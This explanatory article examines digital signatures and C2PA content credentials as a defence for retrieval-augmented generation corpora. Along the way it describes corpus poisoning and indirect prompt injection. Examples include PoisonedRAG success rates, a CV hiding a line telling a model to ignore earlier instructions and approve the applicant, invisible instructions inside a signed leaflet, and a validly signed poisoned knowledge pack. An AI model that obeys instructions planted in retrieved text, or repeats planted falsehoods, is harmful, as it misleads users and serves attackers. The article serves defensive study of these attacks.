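# Cryptographically signed documents as a trust signal for retrieval

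## What it means to retrieve only signed documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a collection of documents, called a corpus, and a language model uses those passages to answer a question. The corpus may hold encyclopedia articles, web pages, company files or government publications. Operators like RAG because they can update the documents without retraining the model. But anyone who can get a document into the corpus can influence the answers. One proposed defence, borrowed from software distribution, is to accept only documents with a valid digital signature, a value that lets anyone check who issued a file and whether it has changed since. A milder version keeps unsigned documents but ranks signed ones higher.

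### One question through a RAG system

Suppose a tax agency publishes a leaflet, and a RAG system answers the public's questions from that leaflet and thousands of other documents. Before anyone asks a question, the operator's software splits each document into short passages called chunks. An encoder, a second and usually smaller model, turns each chunk into an embedding vector, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. Texts about the same thing get similar vectors. The software stores these vectors in an index.

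Now a user asks how much a person can earn before having to file a return. The encoder turns the question into a vector as well, and the system compares it with the stored ones. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the comparison as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where Q is the question, T is a text in the corpus, f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and for texts (they may be the same encoder), and Sim is a measure of closeness. A common choice is the dot product: multiply the numbers that stand in the same position in the two lists, then add up the results. The system takes the k texts with the highest scores, five in most of the experiments below, and copies them into a prompt together with the question and some fixed instructions. The model generates its answer from that prompt. If the leaflet puts the filing threshold at $15,000 and the right chunk is among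 the five, the user should read $15,000.

The formula ranks chunks only by how close they are to the question, regardless of who wrote them. A chunk of the official leaflet has no advantage over an equally close chunk of a stranger's web page, and the model receives the top-ranked chunks as plain text.

### Where planted text gets in

An attacker therefore does not need to alter the model or the user's question. Zou and colleagues list three ways to get text into a corpus: editing a Wikipedia page that the operator later copies, publishing a website that the operator's crawler collects, and adding a file to a company's collection as an insider. They cite an earlier estimate that malicious edits could reach about 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

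The planted text can work in two ways. In poisoning, it states something false, for example that the filing threshold is $25,000, and the model uses it because the operator built the model to answer from the passages it is given. In indirect prompt injection, the text contains an instruction, and the model follows it as though it came from the user or the operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. This can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data; it treats everything in the prompt as text to continue. For that reason, David C thinks the problem may never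 be fully solved.

Software that scans for commands can catch some injections, although David C warns that an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways. It would miss a false statement about a tax threshold, which contains no command. Both injections and false statements arrive inside documents, so a check on where documents come from applies to both.

*PoisonedRAG* made poisoning a standard concern. Zou and colleagues took 100 factual questions from each of three public question sets, chose a wrong answer for each, and added five short texts per question to corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions from the three sets. Without the attack, it had answered 70% to 83% correctly. In this version of the test, the attacker could not read the corpus, query the model or examine the retriever.

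When five texts are planted among millions, the size of the corpus hardly matters, because the planted texts compete with only the handful of texts close to the question. A planted text must score high enough to be among the few retrieved, and it must then lead the model to the wrong answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this by adding more texts that contain the correct answer. In their set-up, the success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* attack on the question set Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% after a medium expansion and to 3% after a large one. A more recent attack held up better, falling from 88% to 50% and then 20%. Redundancy is therefore a useful protection, but a corpus lacks it when, for example, only one leaflet gives the filing threshold.

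Newer models have not removed the problem either. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tried five attacks on eight models, allowing the attacker only one text of at most 100 words. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the single-text version of *PoisonedRAG* worked on 30% to 46% of questions, depending on the question set, while the strongest of the five attacks worked on 69% to 91%. They also tested five defences that operate after the planted text is in the corpus, and the results varied widely by model. On Natural Questions, one defence cut the success rate of their own attack from 69% to 8% on GPT-5.2, but only from 89% to 77% on the small open model Mistral-7B.

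Most research on defences has concentrated on these later stages. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues classified 135 studies by the point in the pipeline where each attack or defence first acts. They found that 42 of 64 attack papers begin with the corpus, compared with 4 of 56 defence papers. They selected the 135 studies from a much larger pool of eligible work, so the ratio is a rough indication, but the gap is wide. They also note that many filters look for passages that seem abnormal, while recent planted texts are fluent and resemble neighbouring texts. Checking a document's origin does not depend on its text seeming abnormal.

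### What the agency does to its leaflet

To make such a check possible, the agency first computes a short fingerprint of the leaflet file's bytes, called a hash. Changing $15,000 to $25,000 in the leaflet would produce a completely different hash. The agency could publish the hash beside the leaflet, and readers could recompute it to check that their copy is intact. But an attacker who replaces the leaflet on another website can replace the hash there too. Kalu and Davis (2025) explain in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that this kind of checksum shows that content is unaltered but not who published it.

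A key pair closes that gap. The agency's software generates two mathematically linked values, a private key that the agency keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. The software then computes a digital signature from the leaflet's hash and the private key. To verify the file, the operator of the RAG system recomputes its hash and checks the signature against that hash and the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered a digit. In practice, nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes.

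The operator still has to know whose public key it is. An attacker can generate a key pair in a second and label it "tax agency", and the forged leaflet will pass the mathematical test. The agency therefore asks a certificate authority to check its identity and issue a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party. Anybody can set up as a certificate authority, so the operator also keeps a trust list of the authorities or signers the system accepts. The forger's key fails this check, even though the signature is mathematically valid.

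Keys also get stolen. When the agency discovers a theft, it asks for revocation, a public notice that verifiers must no longer accept the certificate or key. The notice only helps if the verifying software checks it. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested two verifiers on a Raspberry Pi 5, a very small computer. The tests used knowledge packs, which are signed bundles of chunks that a device receives as an update. Both verifiers refused a pack whose key was missing from the trust list, but only one refused a pack signed with a revoked key.

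Revoking a key makes older documents signed with it harder to verify. Suppose the agency signed the leaflet in January and a thief took the key in June. The January leaflet is still genuine, but the date inside it proves little, because the thief can write "January" on a forgery. A trusted timestamp solves this problem. At the time of signing, an independent authority adds its own signed statement that the document already existed. The operator can then keep the January leaflet and reject anything else signed with that key that lacks proof of a date before the theft.

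All this machinery concerns where the leaflet came from and whether it is intact; whether $15,000 is the right figure is a separate matter.

### Exclude, or rank lower

There are two proposals for what the operator should do with the result. Under the first, an admission rule, the software checks each document before splitting it and leaves it out of the corpus if it lacks an acceptable signature. The forged leaflet never gets a vector, so no question can retrieve it. The rule also excludes a helpful but unsigned explainer from a tax charity.

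The second is trust weighting. Everything stays in the corpus, and the system multiplies each chunk's relevance score by a number that represents trust in its source. If the forged page scores 0.90 for the user's question and the genuine leaflet scores 0.80, a weight of 0.5 for unsigned text and 1.0 for signed text lowers the forged page to 0.45 and leaves the leaflet at 0.80. The charity's explainer remains available for questions that no signed document covers. But the system retrieves five chunks, so the forgery still reaches the model if fewer than five others score above 0.45. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) combines both rules.

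### An idea from software distribution

Patil starts from the idea that poisoning a corpus resembles attacking the software supply chain, the people, tools and websites a program passes through between its developers and its users. In both cases, an attacker slips harmful material into a channel that the recipients trust.

Software publishers have signed their products for three decades. Kalu and Davis trace the practice to Microsoft's Authenticode, which the company announced in June 1996 so that users could check the origin of programs they downloaded, and to Linux distributions such as Debian, which sign the index files that describe their packages. They argue that signatures are useful even when a central download site is well secured, because files leave the site. Mirrors copy them, companies keep local caches, and staff carry them on portable drives into networks without an internet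 connection. The signature travels with the file to places that the site's own protections don't cover. Much the same applies to a leaflet that passes through an archive and a web crawler before it reaches a RAG system.

Kalu and Davis rate signing as between optional and important for a user who downloads a program directly from a secure registry. By the same reasoning, an operator who fetches the leaflet directly from the agency's website over a secure connection gains less from a signature than one who buys a ready-made collection.

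A signature on a finished program cannot reveal tampering that happened before it was signed. Software developers learned this from the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders placed malicious code in the company's build process. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists SolarWinds and Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component, among the incidents that motivated more elaborate schemes. One of these, in-toto, has each step of production leave a signed record, so that a verifier can check that a file came out of "the expected steps" (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026). SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how much evidence a build provides. Sigstore makes keys easier to manage by tying short-lived keys to accounts that developers already have, and it records every signature in a public log.

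From there the approach spread to other kinds of data. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed signed records of origin for images, video and audio, and *VectorSmuggle* (2026) places these records in the same family. Knowledge packs also take their signatures and logs from software. According to *Signed but Steerable* (2026), these mechanisms "bind bytes to keys and to a history".

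### What official bodies recommend

Government agencies have endorsed the components of this approach, though mostly for a different use. The most detailed advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use data from authoritative sources as far as possible, record its path in a signed, append-only ledger, and check hashes after storage and transfer. Original data should carry a signature, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. The agencies encourage organisations to use trusted certificate authorities for this. They also recommend content credentials, the kind of signed record that C2PA specifies, but caution that these alone do not show whether the content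 is "true".

The agencies' advice on signatures covers datasets used for training, fine-tuning and other processes that change a model's parameters. Retrieving documents from a corpus doesn't change those parameters, so the advice applies to RAG only by analogy. Their advice on sources also covers data used to operate AI systems. They say an organisation that lacks the resources to vet material crawled from the web should not use it until some trust infrastructure exists.

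A second joint publication, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), followed on 6 March 2026. It counts data among the components of the AI supply chain, along with models, software, hardware and outside services. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the publication tells organisations to quarantine and test outside data before bringing it into internal systems, and to use hashes, digital signatures and records of the data's history. The quarantine and tests address the data's content, which a signature check does not evaluate.

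*Data Provenance*, an entry in a longer security guide from the research organisation RAND, recommends that RAG systems use trust filters and content scoring so that the model works only from vetted documents, which is close to the two proposals above. Signatures are a smaller part of this advice. They appear with hashes, certificates and public keys in a list of authenticity checks that RAND takes from a British forensics firm, while the signals RAND suggests for scoring sources include citation counts and institutional affiliation. Neither RAND nor the NSA and its partners recommend that a RAG system refuse every unsigned document.

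Anyone building such a system must first decide what a valid signature can be evidence of. They then have to get text signed, find out how much of the text they need is signed, and verify documents as they are added. After that, they have to choose whether to exclude unsigned documents or rank them lower, protect the index once documents are split into pieces, and handle stolen keys and signers who publish harmful text.

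## Deciding what a valid signature can count for

Suppose the operator's software reports that the tax agency's leaflet has a valid signature. The operator wants to conclude that the leaflet gives the right filing threshold and that a model can safely read it. That conclusion involves eight separate claims, and the signature doesn't support most of them.

| Claim about the leaflet | What supports it |
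|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the bytes since signing | The hash and the signature |
| A particular private key made the signature | The signature and the matching public key |
| The key belongs to the tax agency | The certificate authority's identity check, and the operator's decision to accept that authority |
| The agency wrote the text | Nothing in the signature |
| The agency has authority on the subject | Nothing in the signature |
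| The text is current | Nothing in the signature; a trusted timestamp shows only that the text already existed |
| The text is true | Nothing in the signature |
| The text is harmless to a model that reads it | Nothing in the signature |

### The bytes, the key and the name

The mathematics supports the first two claims. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* says that signatures are used to detect unauthorised changes and authenticate the signatory. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) says that forging a signed C2PA manifest is computationally infeasible as long as the signing algorithm and the root of trust are sound. The weak points are outside the mathematics. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026), a conceptual paper about trust in institutions, lists stolen keys, software bugs and capture of the signing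 system as the ways this layer fails.

A valid signature shows only that a document is unchanged since signing, so it can't be used to detect earlier alterations. C2PA's explainer for its credentials gives the example of a picture cropped with a tool that keeps no record. If a second tool then signs the cropped picture, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop.

A valid signature covers only the bytes included in the hash. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a hard binding (the hash that ties a manifest to its file) can cover all or part of a file. Version 2.2, from May 2025, lets signers leave a file's ordinary metadata out of one type of hash. If the operator's software indexes a title or description from those excluded fields, anyone could have edited that text without breaking the signature.

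The third claim depends on people as well as mathematics, because somebody at a certificate authority had to check that the applicant was the tax agency. Software can report the two kinds of result separately. docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, a documentation page for a C2PA software library, defines "Valid" as meaning that the manifest is well formed and the integrity checks succeed. "Trusted" also requires a certificate that leads back to a trusted root. By these definitions, a key that a forger made could be enough for "Valid", so an operator who tests for "Valid" instead of "Trusted" loses support for the third claim without noticing.

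With C2PA, the operator also needs to check whose name is on the certificate, since it may be a product's. The coalition's trust list covers authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software, and C2PA describes a camera or an editing program signing with its own key. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, an independent review for the World Privacy Forum, report that version 2.0 removed the identity of people and organisations from the core specification in January 2024. A leaflet could therefore have a fully trusted credential that names the program used to make it but not the agency.

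An extension, Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, fills this gap by letting a named person or organisation add their own signature. Readers should generally take this signature as a sign that the party authorised the content or actively took part in it. A 2024 draft from Creator Assertions refers to files that the named party produced or that someone else produced on their behalf. The signature therefore shows that the party was involved, but not necessarily that they created the content.

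The specification distinguishes between statements the signer made and statements the software merely gathered while preparing the manifest. An author's name could be of the second kind. The signature would then protect the name from later changes, but the signer would not be vouching for it.

### Authorship, authority and truth

*Witnessd* (Condrey, 2026) illustrates the problem of authorship with an example in which Alice signs a document with her private key. The signature shows that she has the key and attests to the content, but a language model could have generated every word.

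Condrey proposes to narrow the gap with software that adds delays of 0.5 to 3 milliseconds to a writer's keystrokes. The software computes each delay from a secret and the current state of the document, so a forger who lacks the secret cannot reproduce the pattern. In Condrey's tests, all 1,000 genuine records passed and all 30,000 forgeries failed. But the records show only that someone typed the text, so a person who retypes a model's answer also gets a valid record.

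Authorship probably matters less for retrieval than in a dispute about plagiarism. If a contractor drafts the leaflet and the agency signs it, the agency has adopted $15,000 as its own figure. The operator needs endorsement by a known body, and a signature is good evidence of that if the body reads what it signs.

Authority is harder to judge from a signature, because the certificate authority checks the agency's name but not its knowledge of tax law. *Civilizational Metamaterials* uses the term "institutional provenance" for the missing assurance, which comes from the signing body's reputation, and warns that corruption or incompetence can undermine it while every signature stays valid. The paper argues that a corrupt institution with perfect signatures is more dangerous than a sound one with weak signatures, because the valid signatures give false assurance.

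It gives no measurements for that ranking, and in a RAG system the harm would depend on the operator's rule. A system that prioritizes signed text over all other text would amplify a bad signer's errors, whereas one that only records who signed would not. A signer's authority also varies by subject. The agency's signature should count for a lot on a leaflet about filing thresholds and very little on one about vaccines, although both would pass the same check.

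C2PA states in its explainer that provenance by itself cannot settle whether the content of an image or video is "true, accurate or factual". It also states, and repeats in a white paper on common questions (C2PA, 2025), that content credentials do not establish whether the history recorded in a manifest is "true". They show that this history is well formed, free from tampering and signed by a party associated with a known trust list, so a manifest that records the wrong author can still pass validation.

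Version 2.2 of the C2PA specification lists fifteen status codes that a verifier can return for a successful check. They cover matching hashes, signatures, certificates, timestamps and the accessibility of remote data, and none concerns accuracy or safety. Kaye and Dixon, who confirmed this with the chair of C2PA's technical working group, conclude that the process assesses how trustworthy the signer is and leaves readers to judge what the signer has supplied.

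A signer whose identity is known can still be wrong about a software flaw. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes platforms that receive many plausible but baseless reports and are moving towards requiring researchers to sign their evidence. A signature lets the platform identify who submitted a report, but someone still has to test whether the attack it describes is possible.

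An operator who infers "this is probably right" from "the agency signed this" is therefore relying on their own knowledge of the agency. That can be reasonable, since tax agencies usually state their own thresholds correctly, and a signature lets the operator apply that track record to a copy of the leaflet found anywhere.

### Four documents put to the test

The first case is a leaflet that the agency signed two years ago, when the threshold was $15,000. The agency has since raised the threshold to $16,000 and issued a new leaflet. The old one is intact, comes from the agency, and was correct when it was signed. A trusted timestamp does not show that the leaflet has been superseded, and it can help the leaflet continue to pass validation. C2PA recommends timestamps partly because they keep a manifest valid after the signer's certificate has expired.

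If both leaflets are in the corpus, they are about equally close to the question and have the same signer, so neither an admission rule nor trust weighting provides a basis for preferring the new one. The operator needs separate information about versions. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, the study that tested signed knowledge packs on a Raspberry Pi, treats freshness as a separate layer, with sequence numbers and expiry dates, because a pack can be outdated and still validly signed.

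*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter that excluded every document whose hash was missing from a list of registered files. Such a filter cannot distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, and amendments are what users of building regulations need most. Signatures work better than a hash list here because an authority can sign an amendment that the operator has never seen. But the operator cannot determine from the signature alone which older text the amendment replaces.

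The second document is a page on the agency's website with a box for public comments. A stranger writes that the threshold is $25,000, and the agency's publishing system signs the whole page, comment included. The signature is genuine and covers every byte, but a hash contains no information about who supplied which bytes. When the operator's software splits the page into chunks, the stranger's comment may become its own chunk and count as signed by the tax agency, without the stranger needing a key.

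The agency could avoid this by signing only its own text, since a hard binding can cover part of a file. That works only if the operator's software keeps track of which part. C2PA also lets a signer list the components of a larger work, called ingredients, each with its own history if it has one. The white paper's example is a clip within a longer video. A publisher would have to record every comment as an ingredient in the same way. C2PA cautions that a later reader usually cannot recheck an ingredient's hash, because the manifest does not normally include the original data. The reader sees a record that the signer's tool checked the ingredient when adding it.

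Now suppose a contractor delivers the leaflet as a finished file containing an instruction to language models in text that is invisible on the page. The agency's staff read the visible page, find it correct and sign the file. The hash covers both the hidden and the visible text, so the check passes. As David C's explanation of prompt injection implies, the signature gives the model no boundary between the leaflet's facts and the contractor's instruction. The agency would be more likely to catch the instruction if, before signing, its staff inspected the extracted text that a model will receive.

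It is odd to ask signers to vouch that a text is harmless, because that depends on the reader. An instruction that one model ignores may steer another, and no publisher can vouch for how a text will affect models that do not exist yet. The same instruction can also do more harm in a system that can send emails than in one that only answers questions. Even an honest security bulletin that quotes an injection as an example might set off the behaviour it warns about.

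The fourth document is the tax charity's explainer, which is accurate and unsigned. The missing signature leaves open where the page came from and whether anyone has altered it, but is not direct evidence that anything is wrong. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. It adds that the coalition does not intend a two-tier system in which such media are universally less trusted.

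Kaye and Dixon report worries that this will happen anyway. They cite a researcher who used C2PA during an election observation mission and who expected warnings about an "unknown" origin to confuse people and cause distrust. An operator who excludes or downgrades unsigned text creates two tiers deliberately, so the question is how much a missing signature is really worth as evidence. Bayes' rule gives a way to work it out:

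odds that a signed document is planted = odds before checking × P(signed | planted) / P(signed | genuine)

The same calculation works for an unsigned document, with "unsigned" in place of "signed". Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of genuine documents on a subject have an accepted signature, compared with 0.1% of planted ones. A signature then lowers the odds that a document was planted by a factor of 200, while a missing signature raises them by a factor of only about 1.25 (0.999/0.8). If publishers signed 95% of genuine documents, a missing signature would raise the odds by a factor of about 20.

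Where few publishers sign, a signature is strong evidence that nobody planted the document, but a missing signature is only weak evidence that someone did. An operator may still exclude unsigned text because one planted page could do great harm, even though the missing signature makes the charity's page only slightly more suspect.

The calculation also depends on attackers finding it hard to get their text signed. If careless signers sign 10% of the planted documents in the first example, a signature divides the odds by only two.

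### A poisoned pack with a valid signature

*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* reports an experiment in which the attacker's text gets signed. Georgios Feretzakis and Alexandros Papaspyridis, who published the study in October 2026, began with a clean knowledge pack of 950 passages. The passages came from 28 Wikipedia articles in SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading-comprehension questions. The system retrieved three passages per question and passed them to Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. They prompted the model to answer only from the passages or to reply that the question was unanswerable.

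The researchers chose 30 questions that the model had answered correctly from the clean pack. For each question, they wrote five short passages that restated it and asserted a wrong answer taken from another question of the same type. They added these 150 passages to the pack and used the publisher's own key to sign the result as a newer version. Both verifiers accepted it, including the stricter one, which also checks version, expiry and revocation. The verifiers worked correctly, because the pack was authentic in every respect that they test.

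Poisoned passages reached the model for all 30 questions and filled an average of 2.9 of the three places. Correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the injected answer to 14 questions (misinformation), declined to answer 15 (loss of service) and gave some other answer to one.

The system also had checks that did not depend on signatures. One was a relevance gate, which withholds an answer if the best passage is too dissimilar to the question. It is meant to catch questions that the corpus does not cover, and it did that well elsewhere in the study. The threshold was a similarity of 0.50. The best passage scored 0.60 on average for ordinary answerable questions and 0.80 for the targeted questions with the poison in place. The gate stopped none of the 14 injected answers, because a passage that repeats the question is very similar to it.

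The second check used a separate model to estimate the probability that the answer follows from at least one retrieved passage. The planted passages stated the wrong answers outright, so those answers received an average probability of 0.92, and the check rejected none of them. A simpler test looked for the answer's words in the retrieved passages and rejected one. After all the checks, 13 of the 14 injected answers remained.

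This entailment check was poor. The researchers had set its threshold to keep at least 90% of correct answers, and because the small checking model gave about a tenth of correct answers a probability below 0.001, the threshold ended up close to zero. They suggest that a larger model might verify better. That could help with other errors but not this one, because even a perfect checker would find that the planted passage supports the planted answer. All three checks compare the question, the passages and the answer only with one another, not with outside facts. Since planted passages filled nearly every place, the model rarely had a genuine passage that could have contradicted them.

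The figures should not be generalised far. They come from one small model, one English dataset and 30 questions that the researchers chose because the model had answered them correctly. The researchers added a large amount of poison, equal to 15.8% of the original pack, and did not look for the smallest amount that would work. The poisoned passages followed a template, so a human curator might notice them more easily than the subtler texts used in other attacks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work for a company that sells software in this area, though they used open-source tools and released their code and data.

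The experiment also does not measure how often a publisher would sign such a pack. The researchers assumed that the publisher had mistakenly signed one and measured what happened afterwards. Their result is persuasive about what follows signing, because the reasons for it do not depend on the model's size or the device. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that the publisher has to establish trust in the content before signing, by selecting sources and testing the pack for attacks.

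### Fewer attackers, and someone to ask

An attacker in that experiment would need the publisher's key, or enough influence over the publisher to get 150 passages into the pack. Most people who might want to mislead a RAG system have neither. Zou and colleagues list three ways into a corpus, and two of them, editing a Wikipedia page and putting up a website, are open to almost anyone. Requiring an accepted signature blocks the website route, so the attacker would have to steal a key, corrupt a signer or become an insider, all of which take more effort and carry more risk.

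The experiment with building regulations gives some support to this argument. The filter that excluded unregistered documents was the most effective layer in the study. It blocked all the poisoned text chunks, and the attacks that still succeeded went through descriptions in a graph that the system had built from the documents. The filter used a list of hashes rather than signatures, but like a signature check, it admitted documents according to their origin. Because it did not check their content, an attacker gained nothing by writing a more convincing lie.

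Requiring signatures blocks malicious Wikipedia edits only if no accepted signer signs the edited text. If a company downloads the encyclopedia, packages it for RAG systems and signs the package, any malicious edit inside carries the company's signature, just as the stranger's comment carried the agency's. The requirement keeps out strangers' text only to the extent that accepted signers exclude it from what they sign, so an operator has reason to ask about a signer's editorial process as well as its identity.

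The other benefit is that signatures help the operator trace errors. If a user of the tax system complains after being told that the threshold is $25,000, an operator that has kept a log can find the chunk behind the answer, the document it came from and the key that signed the document. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* recommends such a log for knowledge packs, with the pack's version, the retrieval scores and the cited passage stored for every query. The operator can then withdraw the pack and look for other material from the same signer. With an unsigned web page, the operator may have only an address whose contents have since changed.

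A signature is also evidence that the operator can show to others. NIST calls this non-repudiation, meaning that the recipient can demonstrate to a third party that the claimed signatory made the signature, so the signatory cannot easily deny it later. Public logs can strengthen this evidence. *Civilizational Metamaterials* describes a standard called SCITT, under which an institution submits its signed statements to a service that issues receipts from an append-only log. Other parties then hold proof of each statement, so the institution cannot quietly disown it.

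In Condrey's account, a vague doubt such as "the document could have been faked" is easy to raise, and evidence is useful when it forces a doubter to make a specific allegation that others can test. An agency that wants to disown a signed leaflet has to allege something like the theft of its key between two dates, which investigators can look into.

A signature traces a false document only to the name on the certificate. If that name is a tax agency, the agency must still find out whether the signer was an employee, a contractor or someone who stole the key. If it is an editing program with millions of users, the operator learns very little. The prospect of exposure also deters only signers with a reputation to lose, such as tax agencies and established publishers, and not a company set up last month to obtain a certificate. Exposure also comes too late for a user who has already relied on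 the wrong filing threshold and failed to file a return.

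## Attaching a signature to text

An image file has space for metadata, where a camera can store a signed record. A plain text file contains only characters, and people often copy the text without the file. C2PA, which began with images, video and audio, was therefore late to support text. In January 2026, it listed plain text documents among the new file types in version 2.3 of its specification. Version 2.4 has separate methods for HTML, files that can contain comments, and plain text.

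The tax agency could also sign its leaflet as a PDF or publish the signature in a separate file. These options differ in what happens to the signature when somebody copies, reformats or excerpts the leaflet, which matters because a RAG system reformats and excerpts every document it takes in.

### Inside a manifest

A C2PA manifest contains assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Assertions are statements about the file, for example that the agency's software created it. One assertion, the hard binding, contains the file's hash. The claim lists references to all the assertions, with a hash of each. The claim signature is the digital signature that the signer's software makes over the claim.

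Suppose an attacker changes $15,000 to $25,000 in a signed leaflet. The leaflet no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If the attacker updates the hard binding, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If the attacker updates the claim too, the claim signature fails, and only the holder of the private key can make a new signature.

A file that passes through several tools can accumulate several manifests, which C2PA keeps together in a manifest store. The last one is the active manifest. A verifier checks the file against the hard binding in that manifest, because the earlier ones describe earlier states of the file.

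### Why the hash skips the manifest

A manifest inside a file cannot be part of that file's hash. The signer would need the hash to finish the manifest, and the finished manifest to compute the hash. If T is the text, M the manifest and H the hash function, M would have to contain H(T + M), and with a sound hash function there is no practical way to find such an M. C2PA's solution is an exclusion range, which gives the position and length of the bytes to skip:

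h = H(file without the n bytes that start at position s)

In one example from the specification, s is 9,960 and n is 4,213. The hash covers everything before byte 9,960 and everything from byte 14,173 onwards. Someone could alter bytes inside the gap without changing h, so the verifier has to check the gap's contents separately.

The manifest records the exclusion range, so the signer needs to know the manifest's length before completing it. The signer's software solves this by reserving more space than the manifest needs and filling the rest with zeros.

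A format could instead list the bytes that the hash includes. In its implementation guidance, C2PA says it rejected this approach because an attacker could add content outside the listed bytes, changing what people see while the hash still matched. With an exclusion list, the hash covers any added content outside the excluded bytes.

### A script or a link in HTML

For a web page, the agency can put the manifest in the page or link to it. The manifest or link goes in the page's head, a part of the HTML file that browsers do not display.

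The agency's software hashes the finished page, builds and signs the manifest, encodes it as letters and digits, and inserts it into the page as a script element. The exclusion range covers the whole element, so removing the element restores the original page byte for byte.

To link to the manifest, the software first inserts a link element containing the address where the manifest will be, then hashes the entire page. It signs the manifest and publishes it at that address. Because the hash covers the link, an attacker cannot change the address without causing a hash mismatch. According to *c2pa-html*, the documentation for a software library from the company WritersLogic, the external link is the specification's preferred method. The specification also allows only one manifest association per page, and a verifier must reject a page that has two.

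Both versions survive exact copying of the HTML file, though the link also depends on the manifest's address continuing to work. Neither survives a change to the HTML, even if the page looks the same. A content management system, a delivery network or a formatter may change the style of quotation marks in the code or collapse spaces, and the hash then no longer matches. The agency therefore has to sign the page after these programs have finished. If the page changes, an external manifest is easier to replace, because the agency can publish a new one at the same address without editing the page again. A page that shows each visitor the current time would need a new signature for every visit.

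The RAG operator's crawler has to save the page exactly as the server sent it. Some crawlers open the page in a browser and save the browser's rewritten version instead. Converting HTML to text usually discards the head, including the script or link that carries the manifest. Copying a paragraph from the browser also loses the manifest. Even if the manifest survived, the extracted text would not match a hash of the HTML.

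### A block in a comment

Programs, configuration files and many other text formats allow comments, which are notes that the software ignores. Some files instead begin with front matter, a short section of settings. C2PA's second method puts the manifest, or its address, between two fixed markers in one of these places. In a Python file, the block looks like this:

`# -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- address of the manifest -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----`

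The signer's software chooses the right comment mark for the file type and inserts the block. It records the block's position and length as the exclusion range, hashes the remaining bytes and signs. *c2pa-structured-text*, another WritersLogic library, supports languages such as Python, JavaScript and SQL, as well as YAML, XML and Markdown. The block normally goes at the top, but it goes at the end if the first line has a fixed function, as in many XML files. WebVTT caption files must begin with their own header, so the block follows it. JSON and CSV have no standard comments, so they cannot hold the block.

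The libraries' developers disagree on whether the comment method may be used for HTML. Encypher, a company that sells signing services and maintains a library for all three methods, treats its recommendations for each file type as advice and allows any method for any UTF-8 text. According to *c2pa-html*, the specification excludes HTML from the comment method. A publisher who uses the script or link method for web pages complies under either reading.

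The block is ordinary visible text, so it survives copying and pasting of the whole file as long as no other byte changes. *c2pa-vtt*, the WritersLogic library for captions, warns that converting line endings or editing spaces at the ends of lines will break the hash. Adding a byte order mark, an invisible character that some programs insert at the start of a file, will also break it. A code formatter can easily make such changes. Converting Markdown to HTML breaks the hash too, even if the comment survives. An excerpt either omits the block or includes it without all the text the hash covers.

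### Invisible characters at the end of plain text

An ordinary text file has neither a head nor comments, so C2PA instead uses variation selectors, which are Unicode characters with no visible shape of their own. A selector normally follows a visible character and requests a particular form of it, such as a heart drawn as a colour emoji instead of a plain symbol. Unicode has 256 selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can write any binary data as a string of them.

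The signer's software hashes the text and signs a manifest. It prepends a short header containing an identifying code, a version number and the manifest's length. It then replaces each byte of the header and manifest with the corresponding selector. The result, called a wrapper, goes at the end of the text after another invisible character, a zero-width no-break space. To check the text, a verifier finds the wrapper, decodes the manifest and removes the wrapper. It then converts the remaining text to a standard form called NFC and compares the hashes.

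NFC gives a single form to characters that Unicode can represent in more than one way. An é, for example, can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. The two look the same but have different bytes, and programs sometimes switch between them when text passes through a clipboard. Converting the text to NFC before hashing ensures that both versions produce the same hash. The comment method skips this step because files on a disk do not normally change this way.

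The wrapper survives if someone copies the entire text between programs that preserve the selectors. If a program drops some selectors, the manifest may decode to damaged data. *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the WritersLogic library for this method, offers a checksum to detect this, but the C2PA specification does not include it. Pasting two signed texts into one document creates two wrappers, which Encypher's library reports as an error.

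Excerpts lose the protection. Copying only the first paragraph leaves the wrapper behind, and even an excerpt that includes the wrapper fails the check, because the hash covers the whole text. Reformatting can also make the check fail, because NFC normalization doesn't undo changes to line breaks, ordinary spaces or quotation marks. If someone pastes the signed text into a web page, the wrapper may survive conversion back to text, but the hash probably won't match, because the converter is likely to add menu text or change the spacing.

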